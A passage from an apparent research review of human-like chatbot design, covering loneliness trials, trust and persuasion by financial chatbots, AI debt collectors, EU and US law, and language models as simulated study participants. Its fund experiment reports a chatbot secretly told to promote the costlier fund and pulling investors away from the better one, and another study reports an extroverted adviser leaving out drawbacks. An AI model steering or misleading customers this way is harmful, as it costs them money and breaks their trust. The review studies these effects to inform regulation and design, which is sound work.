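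The March 2025 version also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. The researchers allowed for people's initial loneliness, but they did not randomise how long people talked. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

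*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which 89 people used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks in the summer of 2024. They discussed personal struggles and stress with it and tried to build an emotional connection. Another 60 people used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot, but neither group reported a measurable increase in dependency.

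People may also come to prefer chatbots to other people without feeling dependent. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately after the conversation, so the effect may have faded later. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that such shifts build on each other because chatbots, unlike friends, are always available. It cites the 981-person trial as the most direct evidence.

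A chatbot could harm people without making them lonelier if they text it instead of making friends. In a 2026 experiment by Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues, 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen student, or writing a short journal entry each day. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, texting Sam did not bring the same benefits as texting another student.

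The longer-term evidence is not randomised. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion platform, for about a year and found that those who kept using chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But the people who kept using them may already have been withdrawing from their friends. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about who dropped out.

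These trials make it unlikely that using a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day causes large social harm to the average volunteer within a month. They can't rule out serious harm to a few people, which would hardly change an average. Kadambi and colleagues mention a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after an intense relationship with a chatbot. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a woman who had confided in a chatbot about her boyfriend wrote, "I feel sad that I'm talking to an AI". She was sad because she felt she had no one else. The chatbot may have comforted her, added to her isolation, or both. To find out, researchers would need to follow people like her for much longer than a month, comparing those who use a human-like chatbot with those who use a plainer one.

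### The case for human-like design

A chatbot that talks like a person is easy to use, because people already know how to hold a conversation. Warmth can make a mediocre chatbot more bearable. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, warmth cut frustration by about 0.7 points, a third as much as competence did. On Agnes AI, people looking for information produced more with the warm persona, and truck drivers were more interested in loads when the caller said "uh". The trust game suggests that a friendly manner doesn't necessarily make people gullible.

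In the ten-country study, 76 percent of participants also said they would have preferred a more human-like chatbot than the one they had just used. This does not prove that one would be good for them, and they answered after a pleasant chat about subjects such as food. But ignoring their preference would be patronising, especially since there is little evidence of harm from short everyday use.

It is less clear what they meant by "more human-like". They had mostly judged the chatbot by whether the conversation flowed, whether it understood them and how quickly it replied. A company could improve all three without giving the chatbot a face or having it claim to have feelings.

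## Human-like chatbots in banking and financial advice

A bank customer with £10,000 to invest for 30 years might ask the bank's chatbot to choose between two funds that track the same shares. If the shares grow by 5 percent a year, the customer would end up with about £37,500 in a fund that charges 0.5 percent a year and £28,100 in one that charges 1.5 percent. A customer who takes bad advice may not notice for decades, if ever. The customer may also have to reveal income, debts and savings to get any advice.

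Banking is a harder test of human-like design than a chat about food or a trip because money is at risk, the data are private, and customers often can't judge the answer. Conversations with financial chatbots are already common. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 British private investors, 54 percent of whom had used AI for information about investments. It also cites Bank of America's figure of nearly 50 million users for its assistant Erica by August 2025. Erica has a human name, but it chooses from prepared replies and does not run on a language model. In some studies of financial chatbots, people talked to a language model, while in others they used an older program or only read a description.

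### Emma and XRO23

In *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence on Trust*, Ng, Coopamootoo and colleagues (2020) asked 410 people in Britain to imagine that a reputable bank they already used had developed a chatbot. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of two descriptions, without talking to a chatbot. One group of 191 read about XRO23, a financial expert that could analyse their spending and set money aside. The other 219 read almost the same text about a chatbot called Emma, with an extra paragraph on its politeness and its understanding of feelings. Emma would encourage customers with remarks such as "Don't be sad, you didn't have better options".

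Emma did seem more human than XRO23. Readers rated five statements about social presence, the feeling of contact with a person, for a total score between 5 and 35. The median was 16 for Emma and 10 for XRO23. When every Emma reader is compared with every XRO23 reader, the Emma reader gave the higher score in about 68 percent of pairs. But the neutral score is 20, so most readers did not expect even Emma to feel like a person.

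Emma did not significantly change trust, privacy concerns or people's intention to use the chatbot. Yet across the whole sample, people who felt more social presence also trusted the chatbot more, with a correlation of about 0.43. If social presence caused the trust, we can estimate how much Emma should have gained. The 68 percent figure corresponds to a rise in social presence of roughly 0.64 standard deviations, so the expected rise in trust is:

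0.64 × 0.43 = 0.28 standard deviations

With 410 people, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. It found none, which is moderate evidence that a feeling of human contact does not itself create trust. People who like chatbots may simply rate them well on every question. The descriptions may also have left little room for improvement, because both told readers that the chatbot was secure, accurate and from a bank they already used.

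Ng and colleagues also asked people which of nine kinds of data and twelve tasks they would entrust to the chatbot. Fewer people would give their account number, sort code (which identifies a bank branch) or payment details to Emma than to XRO23. More would let Emma connect to their bank account or suggest ways to save, while more would let XRO23 report a lost card. Only the differences for the account number and sort code remain statistically significant after correcting for 21 comparisons. These two results are odd, because connecting Emma to a bank account would reveal the same numbers. Perhaps a request for an account number seems more like fraud when it comes from a friendly stranger.

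Ng, Coopamootoo and colleagues (2021), in *In 'Private, Secure & Conversational' FinBots We Trust*, analysed participants' written reasons for trusting the chatbot. Whichever description they had read, participants named privacy and security most often. This is unsurprising, because they were asked for traits in the description and both descriptions emphasised security. But privacy and security also came first when the researchers asked what else would help people trust a chatbot. Many participants also wanted it to talk like a human, and one would trust it more "if I didn't feel like it was a chatbot". They mostly meant that it should understand slang and avoid stock phrases, which depends on ability at least as much as on warmth.

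### Competence and privacy

In *When Human-Like Chatbots Backfire*, Kamble (2026) surveyed users of banking chatbots in India. Those who found a chatbot more human-like thought it more competent, but they also saw a greater risk to their privacy.

Customers who thought the chatbot competent were less likely to switch to a human agent and, more surprisingly, so were customers who saw a privacy risk. Perhaps worried customers would rather not repeat their details to another party. Whatever the reason, a bank can't take a small number of requests for a human as proof that its customers are comfortable.

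Customers under time pressure relied more on the chatbot's human-likeness to judge its competence. They also have the least time to check an answer, so a pleasant manner might mislead them most. Privacy worries affected whether people switched less when the task was critical, presumably because they cared most about solving the problem.

Among the British readers, by contrast, those who felt more social presence had fewer privacy concerns. They were imagining a chatbot the researchers described as secure, whereas Kamble surveyed people with experience of banking chatbots. Both results are correlations, so neither shows that human-likeness changes how much people worry about privacy. The only randomised comparison, between Emma and XRO23, found no significant difference in privacy concerns.

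The type of business may matter too. Youn and Cho (2023), in *Business types matter*, randomly assigned 520 people to see a chatbot for a bank or a café. The chatbot's picture looked either more or less human, and its name was either Mary or "virtual assistant". For the café, the more human-like design improved people's attitudes and made them more willing to accept the chatbot's recommendations. People go to a café partly for pleasure, while they mostly contact a bank to get something done.

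### Whether a human-like adviser makes an investment seem safer

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a simulated adviser how to invest their savings. The website suggested what to write at each step, so the exchange was more like following a script than talking freely to a language model. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight versions of the adviser, which differed in image (a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer), name (David or a bot number) and tone (friendly or procedural).

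The friendly tone had the largest effect, making the adviser seem 0.29 points more human-like on a seven-point scale. The photograph raised the rating by 0.20 points, which was only just significant. The name David made no difference. None of these features significantly changed how much people trusted the adviser.

Reani and colleagues then looked at how human each person had found the adviser, whatever its design. They distinguished cognitive trust, a belief that the adviser is competent and reliable, from affective trust, a feeling that it is warm and means well. Their abstract concludes that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by raising both. The results support this only for cognitive trust. For each extra point of human-likeness, cognitive trust was 0.218 points higher, and for each extra point of cognitive trust, people rated the recommended investment 0.320 points less risky. Multiplying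 these gives a reduction in perceived risk of 0.070 points. But among people with the same cognitive trust, those who found the adviser one point more human-like saw 0.154 points more risk. The overall change is:

0.154 − 0.070 = +0.084

People who found the adviser more human-like therefore saw slightly more risk overall. Affective trust was also associated with slightly higher perceived risk, if it had any effect. One explanation the researchers offer is that people take an emotional tone as a sign that the adviser is selling rather than calculating.

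The net effect depended on how much people said they knew about finance. Among those who reported knowing little, the reduction through cognitive trust was 0.093 points and the remaining increase was 0.042, a net fall of about 0.05. Among those who reported knowing a lot, the reduction was 0.060 and the increase was 0.161, a net rise of about 0.10. A human-like adviser might therefore reassure beginners and make experienced investors more cautious, which would be the opposite of what is needed if beginners are easier to mislead.

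However, these changes are tiny on a seven-point scale, and everything the researchers measured explained only about 7 percent of the differences in perceived risk. People answered all the questions in one sitting and rated their own knowledge, and Reani and colleagues say the analysis does not establish cause. Participants also did not have to invest anything. A lower perception of risk would harm customers only if the investment was riskier than they thought.

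### The cheerful adviser

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) compared what people thought of an AI adviser with how well it guided them. The adviser ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. People recruited at a university each played an invented investor, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. The adviser asked about their preferences and then discussed four companies with them. Participants ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in them, and the researchers calculated the correlation between this ranking and a financial expert's ranking for the same investor. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

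The adviser identified 70 percent of the investors' preferences, compared with 85 percent for a human expert. With the risk-taking investor it identified only 53 percent, partly because participants confused financial terms and because the model invented preferences. Among 29 people who tried two versions, the adviser that knew their preferences raised the average correlation between their choices of companies and the expert's from 0.11 to 0.31. But when it had recorded half of the preferences or fewer, the correlation was −0.23, so people tended to prefer the wrong companies. Participants hardly noticed the difference between the versions and rated both 5.69 out of 7 for knowledge of the stocks.

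In a separate comparison with 31 people, the researchers told the model to be either extroverted or conscientious. Both are human personalities, so this tests the effect of the adviser's personality rather than how human it seemed.

| Outcome | Conscientious | Extroverted | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert's ranking | 0.26 | 0.12 | Not reported |
| Intention to use the adviser (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.5 | Yes |
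| Emotional trust, everyone (out of 7) | 5.0 | 5.2 | No |
| Emotional trust, where both advisers had understood the investor | 4.7 | 5.2 | Yes |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people trusted the extroverted adviser more although its advice was worse, but both findings are uncertain. The higher trust appeared only in a subset that, judging by the averages, had 17 people, and it was one of 14 comparisons. The difference in advice could also be due to chance. With only four companies to rank, the correlations from random rankings have a standard deviation of 0.58, so a gap of 0.14 between two groups of about 30 would be common.

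The transcripts make the conclusion more plausible. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, and the researchers noticed that it passed over serious drawbacks. The conscientious adviser used more negative and uncertain words and gave a more balanced view. A company that tells its chatbot only to sound more cheerful may therefore also change what customers learn about an investment.

### Steering people towards a fund

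Greubel and colleagues tested how far a chatbot can move people's choices when one option is certainly better. Their investors received 100 units of play money in each of six rounds, worth a quarter of a penny each, and decided how much of it to put into a fund. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9 percent of the final value, and Fund B took 6 units and 3 percent. Because the funds grow equally, we only need to compare what remains of each payment after fees:

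(payment − commission) × (1 − management fee)

For a payment of 50 units, Fund A leaves 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 and Fund B leaves 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. For a payment of 100 units, Fund A leaves 89.2 and Fund B 91.2. Fund A is better for payments up to 66 units and Fund B for payments of 67 or more, however the index performs. The better choice therefore doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, so the researchers could identify the wrong choice for every investor.

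The adviser was a working chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model that identified the better fund 99 percent of the time when asked. The researchers secretly told it to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, but gave it no arguments to use. Another group was told that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank, played by another participant, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. A third group got advice from another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. A smaller group got advice from people who said they worked as financial advisers.

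Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so with each adviser.

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

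The neutral chatbot raised good choices by over 20 points or cut them by almost 30. From these figures we can work out how often it would have to promote the better fund to do more good than harm. If it does so in a share p of cases, the proportion of good choices matches the result without advice when:

0.872p + 0.344(1 − p) = 0.637, so p = 0.55

The chatbot would have to be on the customer's side at least 55 percent of the time. For the less persuasive lay advisers, the figure is about 48 percent.

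Knowing that the bank had a financial interest did not noticeably protect people. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who still chose the better one was 0.8 percentage points higher with the bank's chatbot than with the neutral one. The confidence interval ran from about 7 points lower to 9 higher, so a modest protective effect is possible. The warning was also vague, because investors did not know which fund would earn the bank its bonus. Greubel and colleagues cite another experiment in which a persuasive chatbot steered people towards sponsored products, and labelling the products as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect.

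Chatbots also swayed people who tended to choose well without help. Among those for whom Fund B was better, 87.7 percent chose it unaided, but only about 48 percent did when a chatbot promoted Fund A. These investors knew more about finance on average, but many may have chosen Fund B just because its management fee was lower. People who rely on a rule of thumb like this are easier to dissuade than people who have done the calculation.

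The main reason for caution is that participants had little at stake. For an investor who put everything into the fund, the wrong choice cost about six pence on average. Few people would check a recommendation carefully for six pence, and some may have been happy to help another participant get a bonus. With their own savings at risk, they might compare the funds or ask someone else. On the other hand, real products are more complicated, and GPT-5 mini is weaker than current models.

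It is unclear why the chatbot persuaded more people than the human advisers did. Investors sent about as many messages to the chatbot as to the human advisers, and both mostly talked about fees. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbot's advice as more persuasive, at 6.2 out of 9 compared with 4.7 for the human advisers. It might have favored the chatbot's advice because it had generated that advice itself, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, gave similar ratings. A human name or face can't explain the difference, because the researchers openly presented the chatbot as an AI adviser.

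### Adding a real banker

A bank can also make an automated service more human by involving a person. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this in 2021 with customers at two branches of a German savings bank. The AI was a program that predicted whether borrowers would repay personal loans, not a chatbot. The researchers showed the program's risk estimates to 27 bankers, who gave their own recommendations on whether to invest in each loan.

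Customers then considered ten loans, with €100 to invest in each. They decided once without advice and again after receiving it, and at least one in ten customers was to be paid for one of these decisions. By random assignment, 45 customers learned that the advice came from an AI, 42 learned that it came from a banker working with an AI, and 43 received the same advice as the second group but heard only about the banker.

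The AI and the bankers had given identical advice on four of the loans. Customers followed it in 79.2 percent of decisions when a banker was involved and in 68.3 percent when it came from the AI alone. The difference is statistically significant if we treat all 348 decisions as independent, but they came from only 87 customers, so the evidence is weaker than that result suggests. Across all ten loans, customers also followed the advice more when a banker was involved, especially for riskier loans.

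Customers followed the advice about as much when they heard only about the banker as when they heard about both the banker and the AI, so they did not seem to think the two together gave better advice. Yang and colleagues concluded from a further online experiment that the banker's involvement mainly made people feel more comfortable with the advice. Seven of the ten recommendations were right, and customers who followed them more closely made more money. However, the bankers had not made the advice measurably more accurate, and the same comfort would have cost customers money if the advice had been poor.

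### Debt collection

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines an online lender in China that used human and AI callers to collect late payments from borrowers, who have a reason to resist persuasion. The AI callers could understand speech, answer questions and ask for a promise to pay. Their biggest improvement came in 2021, so they probably weren't built on the kind of language model behind today's chatbots.

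Each month, the company randomly selected a tenth of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). AI callers handled half of these for the first five days before humans took over, while humans handled the other half throughout. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the amount overdue than the humans had. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but hardly changed for the rest of the year. Borrowers first called by an AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments.

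Debts below 300 yuan nearly always stayed with the AI callers. The researchers compared debts just under this limit with those just over it, which should differ only in who called. The AI callers were 9 points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year.

In their first conversations, borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds than on a human, but 21 percentage points fewer promised to pay and 18 points fewer paid the same day. Those who promised were also less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues think this is because people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. The AI's weaker conversation may also have contributed, since its calls were 31 seconds shorter on average. But when a borrower's first call came from an inexperienced human, the harm disappeared within days, which suggests that poor calling skills were not the whole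 problem.

These results seem to contradict the fund experiment, in which a chatbot was more persuasive than people. The debt callers' technology was several years older, but the task was also different. Investors wanted help with a calculation, and following the advice cost them almost nothing. Borrowers already knew what they owed, and the caller had to make them feel obliged to pay it. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI callers sold an attractive loan renewal as well as skilled human callers did. When the AI callers began by saying that they were machines, their success rate fell by 80 percent. Truck drivers who heard that a caller was an AI reacted much less strongly.

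### What the law requires

Greubel and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act has required companies since August 2026 to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, but does not require them to say whose interests the chatbot serves. The Act also does not list personal investment advice among its high-risk uses.

Under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, a firm that recommends a fund based on a customer's circumstances must act in the customer's best interests, even if a machine gives the advice. The firm must not reward its staff for recommending one product when another would suit the customer better. The researchers want regulators to clarify that a similar limit applies to instructions given to a chatbot. In the United States, brokers can't meet their duty to retail customers just by disclosing a conflict of interest. The Securities and Exchange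 Commission has said that recommending a more expensive product is not in a customer's best interest if everything else is equal.

Greubel and colleagues propose that firms automatically check whether another available product offers the same benefits as the recommended one at a lower cost and, if so, block the recommendation unless they can document a reason for it. They also suggest reviewing advice that leaves customers unusually dissatisfied. But investors in their experiment rated their satisfaction at 4.08 out of 5 when the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. With a difference this small, such reviews would miss most of the customers who had received bad advice.

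### When a human manner helps customers

A human manner helps if it leads people to use good advice they would otherwise ignore. The savings-bank experiment is the best example, but the reassurance there came from a real banker who had looked at the loans. A chatbot called Emma or David doesn't provide that check. None of these studies found that giving a financial chatbot a name, a face or a friendly tone left customers with more money.

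There are still good reasons to make a bank's chatbot easy to talk to. Takayanagi and colleagues found that advice depended heavily on whether the model had understood the investor. Many customers don't know the right terms, and a chatbot that understands slang and asks about contradictions would probably give better advice. Someone ashamed of a debt might also explain it more fully to a sympathetic chatbot, though these studies did not test that.

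A chatbot's human manner merely lowers people's guard when it makes them more comfortable without improving the advice, or when it replaces information they need. An extroverted adviser that leaves out an investment's drawbacks does both. Customers in a hurry and beginners may be most at risk, although the evidence for each group is correlational. Removing the chatbot's name and cheerful tone would not be enough to protect them, because an adviser plainly labelled as AI moved more than a quarter of investors away from the better fund.

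### Whether people do what they say

Most studies of human-like financial chatbots measure people's opinions or intentions. Only two of these studies clearly used a working language model, and only one of those two involved real money.

| Study | What people dealt with | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | Written description | Trust, concerns and intentions |
| Kamble | Survey about banking chatbots | Opinions and switching to a human |
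| Youn and Cho | Chatbot with a picture and a name | Attitudes and intentions |
| Reani and colleagues | Guided, simulated adviser | Trust and perceived risk |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Language model | Rankings of companies, trust and intentions |
| Greubel and colleagues | Language model | Choice of fund, for very small sums |
| Yang and colleagues | Advice from a prediction program, with or without a banker | Investment decisions with real payouts |
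| Choi and colleagues | Older type of AI voice caller | Repayment of real debts |

The studies of opinions mostly varied how human the chatbot seemed, while the studies of behaviour with money varied who gave the advice or made the call. We therefore can't calculate how well an intention to use a human-like bank chatbot predicts what a customer will do, but indirect evidence suggests that it may predict poorly. People preferred the adviser that may have guided them worse, and they were nearly as satisfied with bad advice as with good. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like design raised the trust that participants in Brazil reported but had no overall effect in their trust game.

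What people say they would disclose may also be a poor guide to what they actually disclose. Fewer readers said they would give their account number to a chatbot named Emma than to one named XRO23, but the truck drivers told a human-like caller more. The drivers were discussing their journeys, however, rather than their bank accounts.

Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the fund experiment with larger sums. They would give every participant the same language model, with a name and a warm tone for half of them, and randomly assign it to promote the better or the worse fund. If about 35 percent of people again chose the better fund when a plain chatbot promoted the worse one, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point change.

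## Language models as simulated participants, interviewers and raters

In an afternoon, a language model can answer as 700 invented bank customers choosing between two investment funds, which saves the time and money needed to recruit real people. It can also interview real customers, or read their conversations with a chatbot and rate how annoyed they were. The evidence is most encouraging for interviewing and least for replacing participants.

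### From a profile to a simulated answer

To simulate a participant, researchers give a model a person's profile, a task and a question. For an insurance clerk, they might describe an afternoon of writing letters with a chatbot and ask how frustrated she felt on a scale from 0 to 100. They record the number as they would a real clerk's answer, then move on to the next profile. Some profiles are a line of demographic facts. Others contain what a real person told researchers over hours, which makes the simulation a "digital twin" of that person.

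Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how much the profile matters, and have since redone the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The same people answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took part in economic games and five experiments. They answered again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice. The model then answered as each person, without seeing the answers it had to predict.

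| Measure | Demographic profile | Interview and survey profile | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers that matched the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (two weeks later) |
| Typical error in a question's average, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, compared with real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
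| Effect size in experiments, compared with real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The demographic profile was nearly useless for predicting individuals' answers, since guessing the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3 percent of the time. The long profile did much better and roughly halved most of the distortions, but it did not help with the economic games, where the model still made more calculating choices than people did.

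Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, looked more closely at differences between groups. They gave four models demographic profiles from the General Social Survey and from a survey of values in 63 countries, and compared the models with a simple table of how people with the same profile usually answer. No model beat the best simple method at predicting individuals. The models also made groups look far more different than they are. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the simulated answers. A company choosing a target group from these answers would have picked the wrong one in half of the American cases. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

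Detailed profiles don't always help as much as they did in Park and colleagues' study. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only 0.20. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 94 percent of the outcomes. The twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error we would expect from asking only ten people. Unlike the error from a small sample of people, this error would not shrink if more twins were added.

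The two studies used different models, but the difference in their questions probably matters too. Park and colleagues' profiles included answers to other questions from the same survey, so the model was often predicting one attitude from similar ones. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about new situations, as most experiments with chatbots do. Their twins' answers were also more favorable to technology than those of the people they imitated. For example, the twins rated hiring by algorithm as more acceptable and targeted advertising as less intrusive. This bias is a problem when twins stand in for people judging a chatbot.

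### When the average is right and the spread is too narrow

Suppose 50 clerks use an insurance office's old chatbot and another 50 use a new one. Their frustration ratings average 50 and 44, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. To test the difference, researchers divide it by its standard error:

t = difference ÷ (standard deviation × √(2 ÷ people per group))

For the real clerks, t = 6 ÷ (20 × 0.2) = 1.5. A result needs a t of about 2 to be significant, so this one is inconclusive (p = 0.14).

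If simulated clerks gave the same averages but with 0.70 times the spread, as in Park and colleagues' demographic simulations, the standard deviation would be 14. Then t = 6 ÷ (14 × 0.2) = 2.1, which is significant (p = 0.035). The effect size would rise from 0.30 to 0.43 only because the simulated clerks resemble each other too much.

Researchers who used the simulation to plan a real experiment would also recruit too few people. They would need about 87 clerks per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the simulated effect of 0.43. Detecting the true effect of 0.30 with the same probability requires about 175 per group, so their experiment would have only about a 50 percent chance of detecting it.

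The narrow spread of simulated answers explains only part of the exaggerated effects that Park and colleagues found. A spread 0.70 times that of human answers would make effect sizes 1.4 times too large (1 ÷ 0.70), but the simulated effects were 8.2 times too large. Unless the simulated answers were far more uniform in the experiments than in the survey, the model must also have exaggerated the differences between averages. In one experiment, people showed almost no effect (0.04, not significant), but the demographic simulation produced a significant effect of 0.23.

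Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published experiments with language models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also gave significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. Most published studies report an effect, so a simulation that nearly always finds one will match most of them.

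*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) adds that GPT-4 reproduced only 46 to 63 percent of the interaction effects, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Many of the most useful findings about chatbots are interaction effects. For example, Crolic and colleagues found that giving a chatbot a name and a face put off angry customers but not neutral ones.

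Models' training data may also include reports of the experiments they are repeating. Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed a strong preference for the default option in a famous experiment on default effects, but not in a new one.

### Using real answers to correct simulated ones

Hullman and colleagues argue that simulations can help researchers explore ideas, but a model's success in one experiment doesn't guarantee that it will be right in the next. For firm conclusions, they recommend statistical calibration, which combines simulated answers with some from real people.

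Suppose 100 real clerks rate their frustration at 52 on average, and simulations of the same clerks average 43. The model is therefore 9 points too low. If 1,000 other simulated clerks average 40, the simplest corrected estimate is:

40 + (52 − 43) = 49

This is lower than the real clerks' average because the simulations suggest that these 100 clerks were more easily frustrated than most. The method works only if the real clerks are a fair sample of the group being studied.

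Combining real and simulated participants may not save much money. With the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, and the best possible weighting of the two sources, 100 real people and an unlimited number of simulated ones would give about as precise an estimate as 100 ÷ (1 − 0.20²) ≈ 104 real people.

### A medical chatbot with real and simulated users

Surveys test whether a model can answer a question as a person would. To replace participants in a chatbot experiment, a model also has to hold a conversation as a person would, including leaving things out and misunderstanding replies. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

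The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

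The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. They then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use simple language and not invent symptoms. These simulated patients consulted the same three chatbots in 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
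| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as those with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. This implies that roughly 47 percent of them named one. A company that had tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would have expected it to help.

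In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of their conversations with real people, compared with 95 percent when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and only seven of these people added symptoms later. People also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of them relevant. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

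Bean and colleagues did not test why simulated patients did better. One possible reason is that GPT-4o still had medical knowledge after being told it had none. It could still pick out the important symptoms and recognise the right condition in a list, whereas a real person with a headache may not think a stiff neck is worth mentioning.

The simulated patients also varied too little. Each scenario ran ten times with each chatbot, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than another, real people did only two to three points better at choosing what to do, and no better at naming conditions.

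Newer chatbots may ask more questions and so depend less on the user's first message. But researchers would have to test that with people, since a simulated patient who volunteers every symptom leaves the chatbot little to ask about.

### Customers who are too easy to please

The same weakness appears in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users ask the same AI agent to change flights or return goods. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users.

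Simulated customers gave more information at once than people did and were much more polite. In one comparison, 49 percent of GPT-4o's messages were polite and 1 percent were short, versus 15 percent and 29 percent of people's. People complained that the fees were "ridiculous", while the model tried another approach. When the researchers told one model about these differences and asked it to behave more like a person, some features improved but its overall resemblance to people got worse.

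Simulated users aren't always good substitutes for real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated how well an AI agent performed on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. They were least accurate in representing speakers of African American and Indian English, so a company relying on them could overlook the customers its chatbot serves worst.

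Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether simulated users rely on an AI answer when people do. In the original experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up. They relied on confidently worded answers 83 to 90 percent of the time and on hesitant ones 6 to 15 percent of the time. The best model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how much reliance differed between subject areas, such as law and mathematics, were less accurate than assuming no difference. Wang and Hu used open models rather than the strongest available, so stronger models might do better. They also had to reconstruct part of the original experiment.

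Some evidence supports the use of simulated users. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did on mathematics tutoring and document writing. A ranking can be right even if every score is too high. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest using simulated users to compare many systems, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds.

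### Interviewing job applicants

An AI interviewer questions human participants, so it doesn't have to imitate them. It follows a list of topics, transcribes each spoken answer, has a language model write the next question, and reads that question aloud.

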